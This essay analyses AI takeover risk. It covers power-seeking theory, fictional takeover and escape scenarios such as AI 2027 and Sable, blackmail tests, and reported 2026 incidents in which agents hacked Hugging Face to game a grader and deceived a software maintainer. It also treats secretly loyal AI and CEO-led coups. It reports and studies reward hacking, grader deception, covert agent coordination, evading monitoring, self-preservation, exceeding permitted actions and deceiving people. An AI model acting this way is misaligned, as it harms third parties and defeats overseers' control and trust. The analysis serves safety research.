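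The 2019 paper also defines the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4. Power in this sense means having good options, which an agent could use to cure diseases.

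The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent observes everything and acts optimally. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares as much about the distant future as about the present. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the optimality assumption by studying a range of decision-makers, including some that learn from experience.

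The step from avoiding shutdown to taking over the world is less well supported. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents which care enough about the future would gather resources to the detriment of others. They say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking agents disempower other agents.

The most doubtful assumption is that every arrangement of the rewards should count equally. Thorstad shows what is wrong with this by adding Dreamland, a network of 96 connected states that the robot can enter but never leave, and in each of which it harmlessly counts sheep. There are now 100 final states, and 96% of the reward arrangements make it best to count sheep. If counting reward arrangements predicts behaviour, developers can make AI safe by building a Dreamland. If a sensible robot would regard all those states as much the same, neither the number of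 states nor the number of rooms predicts what it will do.

He makes the same point about himself. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to assign the numbers that would make him a criminal. These extra possibilities do not make it any more likely that he would have become one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random.

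Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They limit their conclusion about an arbitrary reward function to cases where we have no other information, and note that designers usually try to specify a good one. The theorem is best read as showing what to expect if we knew nothing about an AI's goals from its training. It is little help in predicting the behavior of a system whose training we understand. It also isn't needed to explain why the paperclip maker would avoid counting sheep or being off, since neither produces paperclips.

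### Why people would be in the way

People use resources that a superintelligence might want, but it would not necessarily take them. It might trade instead, because two sides can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The system could buy human labour, or buy minerals from the people who own them.

Trade protects people from a superintelligence only while the system gains more by trading with them than by taking what they have. Suppose a piece of land feeds 100 people, and solar panels on the same land would power machines that do the work of 10,000. The system could gain more by using the land itself than by buying anything the 100 people could sell. It would still trade if the people or the law could defend the land, so this protection is strongest early on, when robots are scarce and human institutions still work. Once those conditions ended, a system with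 no regard for people would have no reason to keep trading.

A superintelligence that cared about people a little could still displace them. Thorstad uses "rapid swamping" for a system that values some goal so much that the amounts it can achieve outweigh the harm of disempowering people. For example, a paperclip maker might value each person's survival as much as a billion paperclips. The survival of 8 billion people would then be worth 8 × 10^18 paperclips to it. If a paperclip weighs one gram, the Earth contains enough iron for about 2 × 10^27, or 250 million times as many, so a system forced to choose between the people and the iron would take the iron.

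However, the system might not have to choose. A billion paperclips weigh 1,000 tonnes, so it would give up nearly 1,000 tonnes of metal per person to keep people alive. That might be enough to house them somewhere else, in which case they would lose the Earth but survive.

People would do better with a system that reserved a fixed share of its resources for them, or that valued each extra paperclip less as the total grew. The Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could collect the rest could leave the Earth's share to people and lose very little. Even mild regard for people could therefore benefit them greatly, provided it took the right form. A completely indifferent system would have no reason to accept even a tiny loss. A young superintelligence would also not yet have the rest of the Sun's light, and its factories would be on Earth, where it would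 compete most directly with people.

The last premise is that the system could take what it needed to pursue its goal. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well be unrivalled, and that even one confined to an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it. The obstacles to turning a software lead into military power also apply here. An AI would also depend on people at first to run the power stations and replace broken chips, so it would soon stop working if it got rid of them too early.

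A system unsure of winning might also prefer to cooperate. Suppose obedience gives it the use of 1% of the world's computers, while a takeover attempt would give it all of them if it worked and none if it failed. If it values every computer equally, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1%, but if the first 1% satisfies nearly all its wants, the attempt is worthwhile only when success is almost certain. Modest goals are therefore safer than unlimited ones, even if neither includes any concern for people. But the chance of success would rise as people handed over more factories and weapons, so a system that cooperates this year may not cooperate in ten years.

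### Takeover by permission

The best-known detailed story of such a takeover depends on this waiting. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain relies on a system called Agent-4 for its AI research. Agent-4 has a jumble of drives rather than a single goal like making paperclips. These drives amount roughly to continuing AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It cares about human preferences as much as most people care about those of insects, more or less. Individual copies don't mind being switched off, since that happens all the time in their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself.

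Researchers find inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. A Chinese rival is two months behind. A joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is advising senior officials, and in 2028 it manages a fast-growing network of robot factories. The American and Chinese systems each persuade their own side to arm against the other. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everybody but is a compromise between the AIs.

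People are rich and mostly content by then. Consensus-1 has no rival, but it waits to act against them because more power makes success more certain. By early 2030, its factories have filled the zones set aside for them. It builds around the remaining human areas for about three months, then decides that people are too much in the way and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Most of the outcome depends on the committee's vote and on what Agent-4 does next. A vote the other way leads to the scenario's other ending, in which people stay in control. After the vote, Agent-4 has to align a more capable successor with its own goals, and it succeeds, although its makers had failed to align Agent-4 with theirs. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. After that month, people voluntarily hand over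 most of the factories and weapons, and more than two years pass before anybody dies.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story does not require superhuman persuasion. It would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe that the AI is safe and are worried about China.

The scenario makes a better case for loss of control than for extinction, because the killing is one of its less secure steps. Consensus-1 already governs in practice and people cannot resist it, so killing them gains it only some land and a little speed. It also stores scans of its victims' brains, and later breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of its work. A system with goals that strange might have kept the original humans for that role. People would still have lost their future, but they would have ended up captive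 or obsolete rather than extinct.

### Takeover by escape

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares imagine a company called Galvanic that sets its new AI, Sable, to work on famous unsolved math problems, using an enormous number of chips. Training has left Sable with odd preferences that nobody intended. During the long computation, it concludes that it could satisfy them better with more resources and without its owners.

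Sable gets a copy of itself out of the company's control, obtains money, and finds people to work for it. It still needs human industry, and it doesn't rush to build something more intelligent because it does not know how to make a successor share its preferences. Eventually it causes a deadly epidemic. The survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour, which gives Sable the machines it lacked. Once it no longer needs people, it makes itself far more intelligent and uses up the Earth, and nobody survives.

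Agent-4 never tries to leave its data centre, because it expects OpenBrain to give it more responsibility if it stays. Sable has to escape and stay hidden for a long time while it is still fairly weak, so better security at Galvanic or an early discovery of the stray copy could have changed the result. In *AI 2027*, the corresponding weak point is political, because the people who could act have already been warned.

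Yudkowsky and Soares present the details of their scenario as one possibility among many, and claim confidence only in the ending. They compare it to playing chess against a much stronger opponent, where you can expect to lose but can't predict the moves that will beat you. The comparison is fair once a superintelligence is actively working against people and has enough resources. But a chess opponent is trying to win by definition, while Sable's motive depends on its training. If training had given it even a firm reluctance to harm people, its skill would not make the same ending likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues are less certain about an AI's motives. They describe Agent-4's drives as a guess, and say there is no consensus about what goals early AGI systems would have.

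## Whether current training produces such goals

The programmers in Bostrom's example give their machine a goal directly and choose the wrong one. Nobody can directly give a goal to a large language model, the kind of system behind today's AI agents, because it has no separate component that stores one. It consists of billions of weights, which developers set through training. A user can tell the finished model to make paperclips, but the instruction is only input text, and the model's training largely determines how it responds.

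### How training shapes a model

Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. The model picks up facts, languages and the habits of many kinds of writer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that a model at this stage is not an optimiser: it doesn't steer towards any particular result. Developers have to train it to steer towards one.

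They do so in the second stage, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, stands in for what the developers want. In programming, the reward might be the share of automated tests that the model's code passes.

A model that earns excellent scores in this training may have learned to write software that works, to write software that passes tests, or to get a high score by any available means. As long as honest work is the easiest way to score well, all three goals produce much the same behaviour and earn the same reward. They lead to different behaviour when the tests have a loophole or the task is impossible.

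Sometimes training rewards the wrong behavior. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on a hacking incident in July 2026. During training, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to reach the original and copied it. The copy matched perfectly and earned a reward, so training made that kind of trick more likely.

A model trained with a sensible reward can also learn a habit that does harm in a different setting. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. Some of them began to contact agents on unrelated tasks by leaving notes in shared storage, even when the tool was switched off. In May 2026, for example, an agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI believes this habit grew out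 of training with the tool, where cooperation earned reward.

A better grader would have caught the copied library, but a habit that spreads to new settings can persist even with a perfect grader. The two faults also make each other worse. OpenAI found that training later reinforced the improvised contact between agents, which probably made them quicker to try it again.

### Tests that leave two options

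These are habits for getting tasks done, which is very different from having a goal like filling the world with paperclips. Researchers have therefore built situations to test whether a model would act against people for its own goals. Anthropic published the best-known set in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers gave the model only two real options, to accept being replaced or to blackmail an engineer who was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%.

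The results can't be due to one company's training, since models from five developers behaved similarly. But they don't show how strong any model's preference for survival was. A real employee facing dismissal can object, ask for a second opinion or look for another job. If blackmail is the only alternative to replacement, we can't distinguish a slight preference for continuing from an overwhelming one. The scenario also resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may simply have continued the story. The blackmail would still harm the engineer, but this possibility makes the test weak evidence of a lasting goal.

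Anthropic has since run simulations on newer models from six developers, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request, from agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. Examples of agentic misalignment include protecting another model and steering a human coworker. Only this category is relevant to the scenario of indifferent goals. Because the simulations are case studies, they show what can go wrong better than how often it does.

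### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a secret code that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the specified way.

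Two members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They got into Hugging Face's production systems and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

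The board began when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within hours, others had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted the flags and received perfect scores. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would check how they had obtained each flag and fail any agent that had cheated. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI wasn't using, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how it worked.

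In an early, more innocent account, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's remark has held up better than the suggestion about cheating. Wijk and colleagues found in the agents' written reasoning that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

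The investigators also used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
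| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the grader seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of these agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI instead emphasizes that the agents wanted to find the solutions online. The investigators' account explains more, since many agents were already sure their task had no legitimate solution. In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass the test.

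The third row of the table is roughly what Omohundro predicted. Credentials and infrastructure would help with almost any way of passing, so agents with different tasks gathered them. His prediction about self-protection was less accurate. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, so that others could learn how the grading worked. Many volunteers had already seen a calculated flag and expected to fail anyway, so they had little to lose. But one still had a very large budget left, and agreed to stop only after others pressed it. These agents were a little like the copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, except that their collective had formed to pass a test.

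Ethical objections had a small effect. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. One stayed out entirely because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents worked hard to deceive the grader, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked results from small tests of how to deceive it. They rarely showed interest in deceiving people.

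These findings about motive are less certain than the findings about what happened. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and may have made the agents' reasons look better than they were. They also could not rule out that it lied, since the same model had taken part in the attack.

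### Whether it was an outlier

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. In the technical report, the company calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents.

Its own data explain why those conditions mattered. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. They rarely gave up, and turned to more extreme methods as the permitted ones failed.

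However, the training that produced this persistence was routine. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it has too many to guarantee that each one has a legitimate solution. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time through an interface that had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and earned a reward. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training and found that cheating and probing of infrastructure had both increased over runs that contributed to the incident.

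OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward loopholes it has observed, so these habits are at least partly correctable. In its preliminary experiments, giving models the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could reduce how often they attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. That is evidence against a fixed determination to break in, because a page of instructions shouldn't be able to remove one. But OpenAI had also told the agents in July to use only the specified weakness and that it would mark any other approach as a failure, and they went to enormous trouble to get around this.

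The word "outlier" also fits badly with what happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents from seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

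That is nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The difference between models may be smaller than it looks, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It repeatedly tried to fool people, whereas OpenAI's agents had mostly tried to fool an automated grader.

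As in the OpenAI case, the agents were trying to finish a hard task. A mistake in the instructions led some of them to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents in other runs misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may treat the maintainer as part of the exercise, which would make its behaviour weaker evidence of indifference but no less dangerous.

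### Consistent aims or a mess

A takeover like Agent-4's needs a system that works towards the same end through thousands of steps. Hägele and colleagues tested whether capable models fail this consistently. They divided a model's errors into bias, the part that stays the same across attempts, and variance, the part that changes between them. Squared error equals bias squared plus variance, and "error-incoherence" is the share due to variance.

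Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an incoherence of 0, because its mistake never changes. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is just as far off on every attempt, but its average is correct, so all its error is variance and its incoherence is 1. If it answers 100 half the time and 120 the other half, half its error is variance and its incoherence is 0.5. A system steadily pursuing the wrong goal should look like the first model.

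Hägele and colleagues gave models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. The researchers predict that AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

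The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all much weaker than those in the July incidents. A more basic difficulty is that an agent can be inconsistent in its methods while pursuing the same aim. The agents on the message board tried dozens of approaches, but nearly all of them were trying to learn about the same grader.

Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts made errors more coherent, and the board may have had a similar effect. When one agent announced a pattern in the unexplained restarts of their virtual machines, others checked the claim and rejected it. A group of incoherent agents might therefore pursue an aim more consistently than any one of them could alone.

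The agents were still often confused. Many joined the attack with no clear idea of how it would help. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Most importantly, either no agent tested the belief behind the project by submitting a calculated flag to see whether it passed, or one did and the result never changed the group's plans. It is reasonable to call this an "industrial accident", as long as we remember that hundreds of agents cooperated for days on something many of them knew was forbidden.

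### From passing a test to a lasting goal

The July incidents show that capable models will pursue success at a task well beyond the limits their operators set, at least when the task is very hard and safeguards are off. They don't show that the models had a stable, indifferent, long-range goal. The agents were trying to pass particular tests, within budgets that lasted days at most. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once others failed to find any connection to its own target, whereas an agent with a long-range goal such as making paperclips would still have had uses for the servers.

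The agents were also not completely indifferent to people. An agent that refuses to trick a stranger by email, while other agents ransack a company, gives some weight to human interests, but not nearly enough. This is closer to the jumble of drives in *AI 2027* than to Bostrom's single-minded machine. It also fits Thorstad's point that the danger depends on how far a system's values depart from ours, though these incidents show how far they depart in only one kind of situation.

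A test lasting a few days is a poor way to look for a goal that extends over years. Developers want agents that can handle longer projects, and rewarding success on those could teach a model to plan further ahead and gather resources earlier. If it also learned that controlling the grader helps it succeed, it would have a reason to control the people who run the grader. Nobody has shown that training has this result. OpenAI's agents went no further than targeting the grader, while AISI's most persistent agent tried to manipulate people who stood in the way of its objective.

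One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot". The strongest reason to agree may be that, before the attack, agents in OpenAI's systems began building a second message board with no memory of the first. They began two days after the company moved to a fresh installation on 6 July, which erased every message on the first board. They had no earlier plan to follow, but training had left them all with the same tendencies, so the behaviour could return even after OpenAI deleted everything they had written.

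## How one owner could use superintelligence to take power

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules their operators had set. If developers learn to prevent this, AI systems will follow instructions, and the danger will depend on who gives those instructions. Tyrants have long had to rely on people, who sometimes refuse orders, and obedient AI systems would remove that obstacle.

### Why rulers have needed other people

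Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce his orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

A plot that needs many helpers is also hard to hide. If each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a plot involving 200 people has less than a 2% chance of staying secret, while one involving five people has about a 90% chance.

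Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from coup plotters' dependence on other people. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Worldwide, however, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter might therefore need AI to replace only the few units that must act, if the rest of the army stayed confused or idle.

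AI could supply the labour needed to take power. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, one company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system by 2030. Since the copies could work around the clock, they would do as much work as 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate depends heavily on the efficiency assumption, and replacing soldiers or factory workers would also require robots. But even a thousandth of the low estimate of 5 billion is 5 million workers, more than the civilian staff of the American federal government.

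### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader, which could come about without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out orders that are wrong but legal. In many places, these could include an order to build an AI that secretly favours the company's chief executive, because no law forbids it.

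People would probably resist if an army or a ministry used AI that was openly loyal to one owner, but a secret loyalty would avoid that resistance. A secretly loyal system could also help build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. An army that carefully tested an AI before buying it might be testing the descendant of a system someone corrupted years earlier.

Nobody is known to have hidden a loyalty in a widely used AI model. Forethought says that the deception researchers have so far trained into AI systems is basic and easy to discover, and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model today would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. Automated research would remove many of the people who might notice, but detection should also improve.

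How well detection works depends on what the auditors can see. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. An outside auditor whom a company denied that access would be in the fourth team's position, probably with a much cleverer model to examine.

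The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding ways to break into software, but let a limited group of organisations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, use it to repair their own systems. Restricting access was a sensible precaution against criminals, but it left one company to decide who could prepare for a new kind of attack.

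Access can also narrow inside a company. Many employees now use the best models because their work requires it, and some use "helpful-only" versions, which have few safeguards and rarely refuse requests. If AI did the research, the company could cut off most of those employees on security grounds, while a chief executive could demand unrestricted access. Forethought recommends sharing dangerous abilities among several groups that can watch one another, such as auditors, employees and legislators from every major party. Adding groups increases the risk of a leak, so their number has to balance that risk against the need for oversight.

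Each of these dangers makes the others worse. A workforce that openly obeys the chief executive can build secretly loyal successors. Those successors can help him while deliberately doing poor work for everyone else, which gives him exclusive access to the model's full abilities even if the whole world uses it.

### From loyal systems to political power

A company head with such systems would still have to gain control of a state, and he might do it through its weapons. If the armed forces replaced soldiers with autonomous machines, and his company's AI had designed the machines or their software, the AI could have secretly made them obey him. He might also hack them. An army in a hurry could reuse the same software in most of its weapons, so a few flaws could be enough for him to disable some and take over the rest.

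Both methods require the army to automate first. Forethought also describes a company that builds its own forces. Its AI invents years' worth of technology in a few months, and the company raises trillions of dollars for factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make small drones, which attack military and political leaders.

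This plan's weak point is that factories are visible. A government that saw one company acquiring most of the country's industry could inspect the sites, limit their power supply or require the company to admit government staff. But it would have to act while the robots were still making ordinary goods, when the company would have paying customers, powerful investors and a plausible explanation for every factory. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want oversight to depend on what a factory could make, regardless of what its owner intends to make.

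The owner might not need force. With better political advice than anyone else, he could win elections, form alliances and find legal loopholes. It's uncertain how much superhuman intelligence would help, because even an excellent argument may not persuade someone who has a strong interest in rejecting it.

### A quiet takeover, step by step

Alex Kastner described one version of the political route in detail in the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025). The scenario reuses OpenBrain, the fictional company from *AI 2027*, but here the AI systems adopt the goals their developers give them.

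In July 2027, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI coders, and a system called Agent-3 runs most of its research. The chief executive thinks the government is about to nationalise or stifle his company. He alone can use a helpful-only version of Agent-3 that keeps no record of their conversations. It estimates that it could make the company's other models loyal to him if he could get around the internal monitoring. He has done nothing irreversible yet. A company ban on unrecorded use of such models, even by the chief executive, would have prevented him from asking Agent-3 about this.

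When he acts in August, he lacks some of the permissions that Agent-3 needs. The company has just discovered Chinese spies, so he pretends to be running a secret investigation and asks a few submissive employees for access. They are the last people who could stop him just by saying no, and they grant it. Copies of Agent-3 then make sure that the next model, Agent-4, will appear to follow the company's rules while really serving him.

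Later that year the President creates an oversight committee of officials and company representatives. The chief executive is only one member and loses his special access, so he looks weaker, but the committee now directs Agent-4, which secretly works for him. When other members consider seizing more power, Agent-4 deters them by exaggerating the risks. It also passes its loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5. The committee doesn't use its ability to investigate what happened in August because no member has a reason to.

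In early 2028, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals. Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to combine the country's AI computing in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The heads of the other companies distrust OpenBrain's leader and demand that their own AI systems examine Agent-5. The government agrees, but Agent-5 recognises the tests and deceives the weaker systems. Officials dismiss the rivals' remaining doubts as envy, and they are partly right. The President could still have kept the other companies independent.

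By the end of 2028, Agent-5 is used throughout the economy and government. The Pentagon is wary of using it directly, so it asks Agent-5 to design simpler AI for weapons, and fails to find the flaws Agent-5 hides in the designs. Every ambitious politician relies on Agent-5 for speeches and advice, but the chief executive's allies get the best speeches and advice. One of these allies wins the presidential election and makes the chief executive a special adviser. Voters could have chosen someone else, but Agent-5 was adjusting the social media feeds that supplied much of what they read about the candidates.

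The owner takes power without a coup, by replacing the President's advisers with his own people until the President remains in office but has no power. Chinese diplomats settle matters with the owner before their leader meets the President. The public jokes about his dominance at first, then comes to accept it as a fact.

The plan depends on a secret crime that takes about two months, and almost everything after it could pass for ordinary politics, so the takeover is much easier to prevent than to reverse. The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the danger seriously would find this considerably easier to prevent than misalignment. The government would need early transparency rules and a way to monitor AI companies that no employee, however senior, could switch off.

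The merger of early 2028 may be the least convincing step. By then, several rich and well-informed people are accusing one man of corrupting the country's most important technology. Even a President who believed none of it might keep their companies going to protect himself in case they were right.

Kastner concedes that he makes four assumptions: developers solve alignment in time, an AI's goals remain hard to check, one company has a commanding lead, and its head is hungry for power. He admits that the first two are in tension, since it is hard to give a system the right goals without being able to see which goals it has. He also thinks that if alignment proved hard enough to need a government-led slowdown, officials would be inside the companies and this kind of plot would be less likely.

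Members of the AI Futures Project put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. If the chance of AI takeover is 50%, the overall probability falls to between 1% and 10%. The estimates would be higher if they included small groups. They are guesses by people who study such dangers, and the tenfold range suggests that the members disagree substantially.

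### Whether he could trust the AI

The chief executive in the story could not tell whether Agent-4 was loyal or was using him to pursue its own goals until it no longer needed him. Its help with his rise would not be evidence of loyalty, because an AI that wanted power for itself would also want a protector at the top.

He would learn little from testing Agent-4. A loyal system would pass every test, but a disloyal one that recognises the tests might pass 95% of the time. If he starts out 80% sure that Agent-4 is loyal, a perfect result would then raise his confidence only to 81%. Better tests would help him more, but the committee and the rival companies could use them too, and might discover whom Agent-4 really served. He knows what training he ordered, which the auditors don't, but he isn't an engineer, so he has only Agent-3's word that it carried out his orders.

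The AI Futures Project hopes this uncertainty will deter people. It should deter a cautious owner, who would be risking great wealth and influence. It might not deter an owner who had persuaded himself that he was the right person to guide humanity, or who expected to lose his position anyway. His mistake would not protect anyone else, because, as Forethought points out, such a coup could succeed for a time and then hand power to the AI.

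### Who could overrule a company head today

OpenAI's founders worried that one person could use AI to take power before they had even released a product. In 2017, they were discussing how to restructure their nonprofit to raise more money, and Elon Musk, one of the founders, wanted control. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, reminded Musk by email that Musk himself feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Sutskever wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you ...". The email, which the AI Futures Project quotes, became public through Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

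Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI, another frontier developer, in 2023. He has since merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX, where he has the kind of control that Sutskever warned about. According to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, he had about 85% of the votes before SpaceX listed on the stock market in 2026. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that only holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive, and he owns around 94% of that class. In 2025 he told investors in Tesla, his car company, that he wanted strong control there but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

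| Developer | Who holds the decisive votes | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, with about 85% before the listing | In effect, only Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with 60.6% | A board that Zuckerberg can replace |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the directors | The board |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; seven founders have 50.1% of most other votes | The board |

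Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta but holds a far larger share of the votes. In 2026, Meta's directors negotiated with him over a new class of non-voting shares that would help pay for AI. They proposed that his extra votes should lapse if he died, became disabled or left, but he indicated that he would not support this, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained* adds that three directors discussed resigning if he would not compromise. The final agreement limited how many shares he could sell and left him in control.

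Anthropic spreads control more widely. Its seven founders jointly own a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most questions, and if most of them can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A trust, whose trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, elects a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, but it can replace the directors it elected with others who could dismiss him.

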